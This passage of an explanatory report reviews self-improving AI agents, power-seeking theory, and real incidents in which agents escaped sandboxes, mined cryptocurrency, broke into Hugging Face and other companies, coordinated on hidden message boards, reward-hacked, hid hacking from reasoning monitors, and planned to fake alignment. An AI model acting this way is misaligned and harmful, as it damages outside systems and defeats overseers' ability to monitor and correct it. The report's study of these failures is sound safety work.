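| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent that makes the edits, but not how the system chooses them | Between 3 and 4 |
| Hyperagents | Both the edits and the way the agent decides on them | 4 |
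| Gödel machine | Any part of itself, in theory | 5 |

The levels describe what a system can change, not whether the changes help. A hyperagent that made its editing part worse by rewriting it would still be at level 4.

To apply the stricter standard for recursion described earlier, researchers have to compare successive versions of the improver. Let $\Delta_n(C)$ be the gain on hidden tests that version $n$ produces with an amount of computing $C$. A system meets the standard if each version gains more than the one before it:

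$$\Delta_{n+1}(C) > \Delta_n(C)$$

The versions must all start from the same agent, because the easiest improvements usually come first and a better improver could look worse if it started from an agent that was already good. They also need the same budget, since a later version might otherwise do better only by using more resources. Each version needs several runs, since one good result may be luck. Wu and colleagues likewise compare studies by their independent tests, resource controls, transfer to new tasks and results over several rounds.

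AIDE² came closest to running this test. Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from the first half of their run and made it the outer agent. They ran it and the human-built outer agent three times each, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent got near its final grade after about 20 rewrites instead of 40, which might mean it works faster, but three runs are too few to tell. The team considered a conclusive test too expensive.

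The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the edits, but the comparison matched the number of rounds, not the amount of computation. An agent that attempts each task several times may use much more computation. The hyperagent experiment has the same weakness, although its hidden tests and its separation of the two parts make it stronger evidence. It also compares only an original editor with a later one. To show that the recursion continues, researchers would need a third version that beats the second on the same test, and none of these experiments includes one.

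### What people still decide

In all these experiments, people set the goal of better programming, grading or research, chose the tests, and limited the number of rounds, the time or the money. No agent retrained the language model it ran on. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a similar practice inside AI companies, where models write much of the code but people still decide which part to improve.

Fixed tests help researchers compare versions of an agent, but they also limit how far it can improve. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares an agent that improves against a fixed test to a student who studies only for one exam. Once the agent passes everything on the test, the system can't detect further improvement.

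Some researchers are trying to remove this limit. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge with researchers at NVIDIA and Flower Labs, describes a method in which the evaluators change along with the agents they score. This could keep an agent improving after it has mastered its original test. But a rising score may only mean that the evaluators have become more lenient, so researchers would still need a separate fixed test to tell whether the agent had improved.

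## What happens when growth itself is what gets selected?

*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring agents on a number that has no maximum, unlike the score on a fixed test. Examples are the disk space they occupy, their social media follower count or the value of their trading account. Nobody would have to set tasks or judge answers. The agent would try things, keep whatever raised the number, and train on it.

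The proposal borrows the principle that "fitness beats truth" from evolutionary theory. By this standard, a system that lasts longer is better, regardless of its score on human-made tests, and "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one". This is a weak definition of intelligence, because an agent can also get rich through luck or theft.

Alhajir and colleagues use disk space as their main example. An agent can easily take empty space, but if the space holds protected files or belongs to another part of the system, the agent has to learn to move, compress or delete what is there. People would guide its development by adding new obstacles. The researchers admit the result is "essentially a predatory operating system" and would be hard to sell. They have begun to commercialize the same framework, with other measures, under the name Superior Agents.

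### How the disk-space agent learns

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, tested the idea in networks of containers, which are isolated software environments like the coding agent's sandbox. They used a small Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Each run has five steps:

1. **Explore:** the model writes code to find out what the system contains.
2. **Plan:** it proposes a strategy, such as clearing a cache.
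3. **Act:** it writes code to carry out the strategy. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again.
4. **Measure:** a program checks how much space the run gained.
5. **Select:** the run can enter the training data only if it gained some.

If $\Delta R$ is the space a run gained, the run qualifies whenever $\Delta R > 0$, however small the gain.

Once the runs had produced about 4,500 rows of data, the researchers trained the model to imitate the successful runs. The new version then collected the next dataset. Each version took five to seven days at first, and later 10 to 15 hours.

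Dodgson and colleagues describe this as learning without any reward or objective, because behavior either survives or disappears. That description is misleading, because keeping successes and discarding failures has much the same effect as a reward of 1 or 0, and the instruction to free space gives the model an objective. The model's survival is also never at stake, since what persists is a record of the scripts that worked.

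### Three lineages

The researchers trained three lineages of 13 versions each, which differed in the data they kept. One kept every dataset, one kept the three most recent, and one kept the three in which the agents had freed the most space. They then tested each version separately in three runs of 100 attempts. These are the average shares of the available space that the agents freed:

| Data kept | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 13 |
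|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| Most recent | 3.4% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Top-scoring | 4.3% | 4.6% | 5.7% |

More than half of the first lineage's gain came in a single round, when the share of its code that ran successfully rose from 26% to 70%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come simply from writing code that ran.

The table also makes it hard to attribute the first lineage's lead over the second to the choice of data. The first lineage was already about eight points ahead after one round, when there was only one dataset to keep and all three rules were therefore equivalent. That early gap must come from chance or some other difference between the lineages. The gap was still about eight points at the end, so the later results don't show that keeping all the data helped.

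Dodgson and colleagues regard the second lineage as their breakthrough and say it shows that improvement can continue indefinitely with limited memory. But the lineage scored 8.7% at version 8 and 9.0% at version 13. A version in between reached 11.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 12.9 points, which is too wide to distinguish that version from one that freed nothing.

The third lineage rose to about 11.6% by version 10, then fell to 5.8% and 5.7% in the last two versions. This lineage trained on scripts that had actually freed space, unlike the self-play loops that collapsed after learning wrong answers. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the top-scoring datasets contained strategies suited to different circumstances, which the model couldn't combine. This explanation is plausible, but the last two versions trained on the same three datasets, so one unlucky selection may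 have caused the collapse.

The skills carried over to another operating system. On Windows, the untrained model freed 3.6% of the space and the first lineage's last version freed 15.7%, though its second version had already reached 13.7%. General programming ability fell slightly. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the untrained model solved 77.6% on the first attempt, and the final versions of the three lineages solved between 74.1% and 75.6%.

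The agents occasionally found new strategies, but much more often merged, refined or dropped old ones. Dodgson and colleagues call this "negative-space learning" because the model improves mainly by ruling things out. The agents settled on a shrinking set of reliable strategies, which counts against the paper's conclusion that the method enables open-ended improvement.

### Did the agents learn to fail on purpose?

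As the agents got better at freeing space, their first attempts at writing code got worse. While the first lineage was collecting data, the share of its code that ran rose from 21% to 85% over the 13 versions. The share of first attempts that succeeded rose from 11% to 55% by the third version, then fell to zero by the sixth and stayed there.

Dodgson and colleagues think the agents learned to fail deliberately, which nobody had told them to do. A failed attempt produces an error message with information about the system, and there is no penalty for failing. A quick, flawed first attempt might therefore lead to a good script sooner than a careful one would.

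A simpler explanation is that the agents could have learned to fail first by imitating their training examples. Training treats every step of a successful run as equally worth imitating, including a failed first attempt. Runs with failed attempts also take up more of each dataset because they produce more rows. A success rate of exactly zero looks more like a copied habit than a judgment about when an error message is worth having. The researchers could test this by replacing the error messages with uninformative ones. If the agents still failed first, imitation would be the better explanation.

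On either explanation, the training spread a behavior that nobody had asked for, because the measure of success took no account of it.

### Does this make reward hacking impossible?

Dodgson and colleagues claim that their method makes it impossible to optimize a proxy, a stand-in for what people want. They have a point about faking, because a program can measure free space directly. An agent can't raise its score with a persuasive but useless answer, as it might if a language model were the judge.

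But an agent can still defeat the purpose of the reward, because hardly anyone wants an agent just to occupy storage. The reward measures only the storage the agent gains, not what other people lose, so a script that deletes an old cache scores the same as one that deletes the only copy of someone's research, if both free the same number of gigabytes.

Alhajir and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining success. They accept any method short of editing the number itself, and say that an agent succeeds if it buys followers or hacks its owner's other trading accounts. If the number is the whole purpose, reward hacking is impossible by definition. By that standard, the search agent that earned a formatting bonus by guessing would also count as successful.

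Earlier experiments show that agents selected for survival can behave very differently from what their designers want. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, placed small neural networks in video games and gave them no reward. A network that stayed alive longer had more chances to copy itself, with random changes, into a neighboring cell. In Pong, a network died when it lost a point. The networks evolved to hold the paddle where the opponent always returned the ball to the same place, so neither side scored and the game never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ended the game and killed the network, so the networks shot every alien but one and kept dodging its fire.

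Both solutions worked very well for survival but didn't help with winning. Schmidgall and Hays fixed the Pong problem by requiring the networks to score points at regular intervals to stay alive. The networks then found a position from which they could score without ever losing a point. The fix worked because it made survival depend on the designers' goal. Researchers still pursue selection by survival alone. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project that evolves agents in virtual worlds this way, hoping to use them as "virtual lab rats" to study intelligence.

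### Would agents with other goals also seek resources?

The disk-space agent takes storage because people selected it for that. According to a much-discussed argument, capable agents would seek resources whatever their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

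Bostrom (2012) turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee afterwards.

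Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the second thesis. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly chosen reward function and $V^*_R$ is the total reward the best policy would collect from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer affect the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

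Suppose each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. With $n$ states to choose from, the average is $n/(n+1)$.

The proof shows that if a reward function makes being switched off best, swapping the reward for that state with the reward for a state the agent could have settled in makes staying on best. So among all the ways of rearranging a set of rewards, at least as many favor staying on as favor shutdown. If an agent could settle in any of 99 other states and cared only about its long-run average reward, shutdown would be best for one in 100 random goals. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, most reward functions make it best to avoid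 dying immediately, even if they have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments with the right symmetries. Real agents seldom meet any of these conditions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, seeking power by heading for the more powerful state is the better choice for only a third of random goals, because another route leads more directly to two of the three destinations. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that real reward functions aren't random, because designers try to choose good ones.

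Later work extends the results towards trained systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. But Turner himself has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. Nobody knows whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as something to avoid.

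### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: power would help agents with many goals achieve them, such agents will pursue power, and they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people get what they want, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other things. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation. Predicting that an agent will resist shutdown requires assumptions about its goals and how much weight each one has.

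Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions, using an example in which "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state. Dreamland is a huge network of states where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. It offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If real agents would go, people have an easy way to neutralize them, and if they wouldn't, counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to the informal argument, because an agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so from Dreamland either.

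In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what follows from rationality alone. He finds that such an agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires intact and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. An agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first. But Gallow says that some of his results depend on which decisions an agent faces, and an agent with a long and difficult project would face different ones.

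*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis. Tarsney proves that some kinds of power are useful for most random goals, but also that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones, so we can't tell which option an agent would prefer without knowing which kind it is. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

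Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends would each accept any pizza order the others suggested, each has full power over the order. Storage is different, because a gigabyte that one program uses is unavailable to the others.

### What disk-space agents can show

The disk-space experiment can't test instrumental convergence, because taking storage was the agents' assigned goal. A proper test would give agents unrelated tasks, such as sorting records, and check whether they took more storage than they needed. It would also have to vary how useful extra storage was, to tell a deliberate means from a habit. The agents' habit of failing first is the closest thing in the experiment to an unrequested means, and imitation may explain it.

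Some evidence comes from tests, reviewed in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), in which other agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to the pursuit of goals by systems with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. Because the tests were adversarial, they show that such behavior is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

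The experiment does show that designers can bypass the disputed part of the argument. Thorstad and Gallow doubt that an agent with unknown or mixed goals would put resources first. When designers select only for resources, they supply that priority themselves. Values the model learned earlier could still restrain it, but the selection rule does nothing to preserve them, and Dodgson and colleagues expected the model's refusals of destructive actions to weaken.

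Penalizing agents when people notice them acquiring resources in harmful ways would help only partly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that such penalties can reward agents for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching. In a container with no other users, a script that takes storage harms nobody, so the experiment can't measure how much damage the same skill would do on a shared network.

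## What has gone wrong when agents trained or acted in open settings?

During training and testing, AI agents have misused their developers' computers and broken into the systems of real companies. Training may have rewarded this behavior, or the agents may have had access to systems they should never have reached. These incidents happened on real networks, but too many things varied at once to tell exactly why the agents acted as they did. Experiments isolate causes better, but they usually take place in simulations.

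### The coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a coding agent built by a team that Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes as affiliated with Alibaba. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring and coincided with training episodes in which ROME was running code.

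The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

ROME took computing power while working on unrelated tasks, which resembles the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, but nothing in the team's account suggests that the agent had a use for the money or that mining earned it a higher reward. ROME clearly had more network access than the team intended. The team attributes the mining to reinforcement learning but doesn't compare ROME's behavior before and after that stage, so the agent may instead have learned to mine from code it was trained to imitate.

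The team responded by building tasks with hidden security traps and training the agent on examples that completed them safely.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents exploited flaws in that server to get online, then looked for answers to their tasks.

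AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

The trouble had begun in training two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. Agents that should have worked separately were soon using the server to share what they had discovered.

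OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet use in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the server on July 4, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new message board the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20.

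OpenAI searched its training records and found that training had rewarded similar behavior. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the part of the environment that held the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned a reward too.

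This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about level in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training that had taught agents to cooperate through an approved tool. This is the strongest evidence among these incidents that a training loop taught the behavior, but OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the break-in.

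Impossible tasks also played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. Some had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra attacks could not have improved their scores.

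Some agents found the message board, described the hacking as unethical in their reasoning, and left without taking part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea. One agent paused because its instructions didn't cover attacks on Hugging Face, but continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization.

The setting also mattered. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold. ExploitGym had run without these because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

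OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It is also expanding its use of rewards for agents that report a broken task or stop safely.

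### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

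| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outsider's machine | It used up its token budget, having tried eight times to give up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | It recognized that the company was real but didn't stop for that reason |
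| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another version |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had reasoned as if the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in its fuller assessment, concluding that the models had shown "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

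The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident. The copies classified 79% of the output as probably coming from real systems, but that conclusion had appeared clearly in the model's reasoning during the incident only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, adding evidence that the network was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without the added evidence.

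Mythos 5 refrained from publishing the software by its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet. A reminder of which systems were in bounds made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. This is a concern for the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton propose, because an agent's recent actions can apparently influence it more than an instruction given a few steps earlier.

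Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abandon its task before it attacked anyone, but a fault in the test software kept it from quitting. The research model decided to stop, but it carried on in most replays from the same point, which makes that decision less reassuring.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. Some training environments reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. Anthropic left some of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A version trained with a wider range of these environments averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for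 the finished model.

Anthropic had also caught some problems during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. After the July incidents, it added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

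Agents can overstep even when testers deliberately give them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, allowed such access in its own tests, and Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions there too. OpenAI says the institute also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol while the model was looking for a way into a simulated network.

### Cheating on code that spreads to other behavior

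MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether learning to cheat can make a model misbehave in other ways. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, using documents that made up 1% of a training mixture. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats.

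As the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehavior also increased, although nobody had trained it to do them. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to pretend to be aligned. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

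The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to break rules in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a large enough penalty for cheating worked, even after the model had learned to cheat. Training a model to imitate only examples that contained no cheating reduced the wider misbehavior only slightly.

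The researchers made cheating much more likely than normal, so the experiment shows what can happen when cheating goes unchecked, not how often it happens. Anthropic later ran a test that more closely resembled the July incidents, using the version of Claude it had deliberately trained on flawed environments. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that model attacked a mock Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. This makes reward hacking in training a plausible cause of the real break-in. But the simulation used deliberately easy exploits, so it measured willingness to attack rather than skill.

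### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Developers often check for cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. Google discovered by accident that training can undermine this check. In a small run that wasn't part of any released model, the penalty for reward hacking depended on the model's reasoning as well as its answers, so the model could reduce the penalty by hacking less or by not mentioning the hacking.

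Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the actual number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled:

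$$1.26 \times \frac{36.4}{11.2} \approx 4.1$$

In a comparable run where the penalty could not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this run to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

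Developers can easily train on a model's reasoning by accident. Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that it had done this in a fraction of its runs, and changed its software to make the mistake less likely.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when nobody has penalized that reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model repeatedly described the network as simulated in its reasoning. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. OpenAI's monitoring might have caught its agents because they wrote openly about what they were doing, but such monitoring would be less effective on a model that had learned not to write about its actions or had reasoned its way to a false belief.

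### Losing safety through memory, tools and workflow

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues measured safety in agents that improved themselves in four ways:

- **Weights:** models trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model writes its own exercises, became less safe than the models they had started from.
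- **Memory:** a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it built up a memory of its past work, and 54.4% afterwards.
- **Tools:** agents that made tools and later reused them behaved unsafely in about two-thirds of tests, for example by using a tool in a situation where it exposed private data.
- **Workflow:** after an automatic search for a better way to organize an agent's steps, its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 46.3% to 6.3%.

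The memory result is the most striking because the model itself did not change. A record of completed tasks seems to have made it more likely to complete the next one instead of refusing. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references restored only some of the refusals. In another example, a customer-service agent learned from past ratings that refunds pleased customers, and began offering them to people who hadn't asked.

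Damage to an agent's memory is easier to undo than a change to its weights, but people have to notice it first. They can't tell from a higher score on the agent's usual tasks that it has stopped refusing harmful ones.

### Was learning or access to blame?

Learning was enough to produce the cheating in Google's run and in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. It was also enough to lead the Darwin Gödel Machine to remove the markers meant to detect its false reports. None of these failures required an open network, so better isolation would not have prevented them.

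The models' weights were fixed during Anthropic's tests, so they weren't learning from the attacks, but the tests led to real break-ins at outside companies because the models had internet access. Isolation would have prevented this harm, but not the models' willingness to cause it. In a sealed simulation of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two later models. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The setting was also simulated, so any model that concluded it was fake was right. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to escape a sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

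In the OpenAI incident, learning and access reinforced each other. The research model was in training while the first message board was running, and its agents built a new board soon after OpenAI cleared the first. The package server then gave them a way to use what they had learned.

Some of the failures could also have happened with a fixed agent in a sealed sandbox. OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Developers also gave agents impossible tasks, and in one case a command for giving up that didn't work. Such faults do more harm in a training loop. An impossible task usually wastes one run in a sealed test, but training on it can reward whatever workaround the agent found.

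## Could rewards taken from the world keep such agents aligned with people?

An AI system is aligned with people to the extent that it tries to do what they want. An agent that learned only to increase one measured quantity, such as profit, might become very capable, but as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, it isn't obvious how users could steer it towards their own goals. They suggest still taking rewards from the world, but using each user's goal and feedback to choose which measurements count as reward.

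### A reward that learns from its user

In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network calculates the reward, a single number, from the agent's observations of the world and its exchanges with the user. If the user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network.

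Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization and describe it only in words. To write it in symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the agent's weights, $w$ for the reward network's weights, $R_w$ for the reward it calculates and $F$ for the user's feedback:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_w(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$$w^* = \arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta^*(w))\right]$$

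The upper line finds the agent that earns the most from a given reward, and the lower line finds the reward that produces the agent the user likes most. A fitness tracker takes readings all day, while a user might give one rating a week, so a few ratings could guide learning from many readings.

Suppose the tracker's readings are converted to scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is a weighted average of the three. The numbers here are invented:

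| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Shorter walks and early nights | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

With the first set of weights, the agent recommends late walks. When the user complains of exhaustion, the feedback shifts weight from steps to sleep, so nobody has to know the right weights in advance. The agent then recommends early nights.

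### What Silver and Sutton claim and concede

Silver and Sutton think such agents could be safer than fixed systems in some ways. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to a pandemic or a broken machine. It could also notice that its behavior was causing concern or distress, and change what it was doing. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error. Silver and Sutton give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, and argue that signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. People similarly set one another targets and revise them after someone games the system. Silver and Sutton add that there is still "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

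They also expect the physical world to slow any self-improvement, because a drug trial takes time however clever its designer is. This limit is weaker for an agent that learns mostly in simulations or by writing code.

They concede that people could lose their jobs to automation, that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. The last two weaken their case for correction, because correction works only if people can see that something is wrong and step in.

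### Getting the reward without doing the job

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, discusses Silver and Sutton's scheme in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees that such agents could become extremely powerful but disputes that the scheme would make them care about people.

His first objection is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or the sleep score by drugging the user. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe the examiner.

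Changing the weights doesn't help against a trick that works on every reading. If an agent tampers with the tracker until all three scores are 10, its reward is

$$10w_1 + 10w_2 + 10w_3 = 10$$

whenever the weights add up to 1. No honest plan can beat that, so no choice of weights would make honesty pay. Byrnes makes the same point about a system that can choose among rewards built from a hundred measurements. If every available reward leads to dangerous behavior, a clever method of choosing among them is no use.

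Silver and Sutton's reward network takes in the user's conversations with the agent as well as data from the tracker, so a complaint about the paint shaker could lower the reward. The scheme then depends on the complaint being honest and reaching the network. Byrnes objects that an agent could get more reward by forcing or manipulating people into giving positive feedback. Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent could respond to people's "distress signals" and "happiness signals", but said he didn't claim to have the answers. According to Byrnes, an agent rewarded for those signals would have a reason to change them, whether or not that made anyone happier.

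Noticing distress is also different from caring about it. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed waiting for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but that knowledge doesn't make them want to help him. Most people care somewhat about others, which Byrnes attributes to social drives built into the human brain. He thinks today's language models inherit much of their kindness from human text, and counts their good behavior as real but limited evidence in their favor.

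Agents that learn mainly from experience would have less of that inheritance. According to Sequoia Capital, Silver's company plans to train an agent without human text or examples, and such an agent would have none of it.

Byrnes concludes that, without new techniques, apparent kindness in such an agent would almost certainly be an act. His argument gives good reason to expect indifference, since nothing in the proposed reward would produce real concern for people. Betrayal would also require the agent to gain from harming people, and this part of his argument depends on the disputed claim that agents with many different goals would seek power.

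### Goals that generalize wrongly

An agent can also end up with the wrong goal when the reward is right. Byrnes has in mind agents that plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A standard rule for updating the estimate, temporal-difference learning, is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

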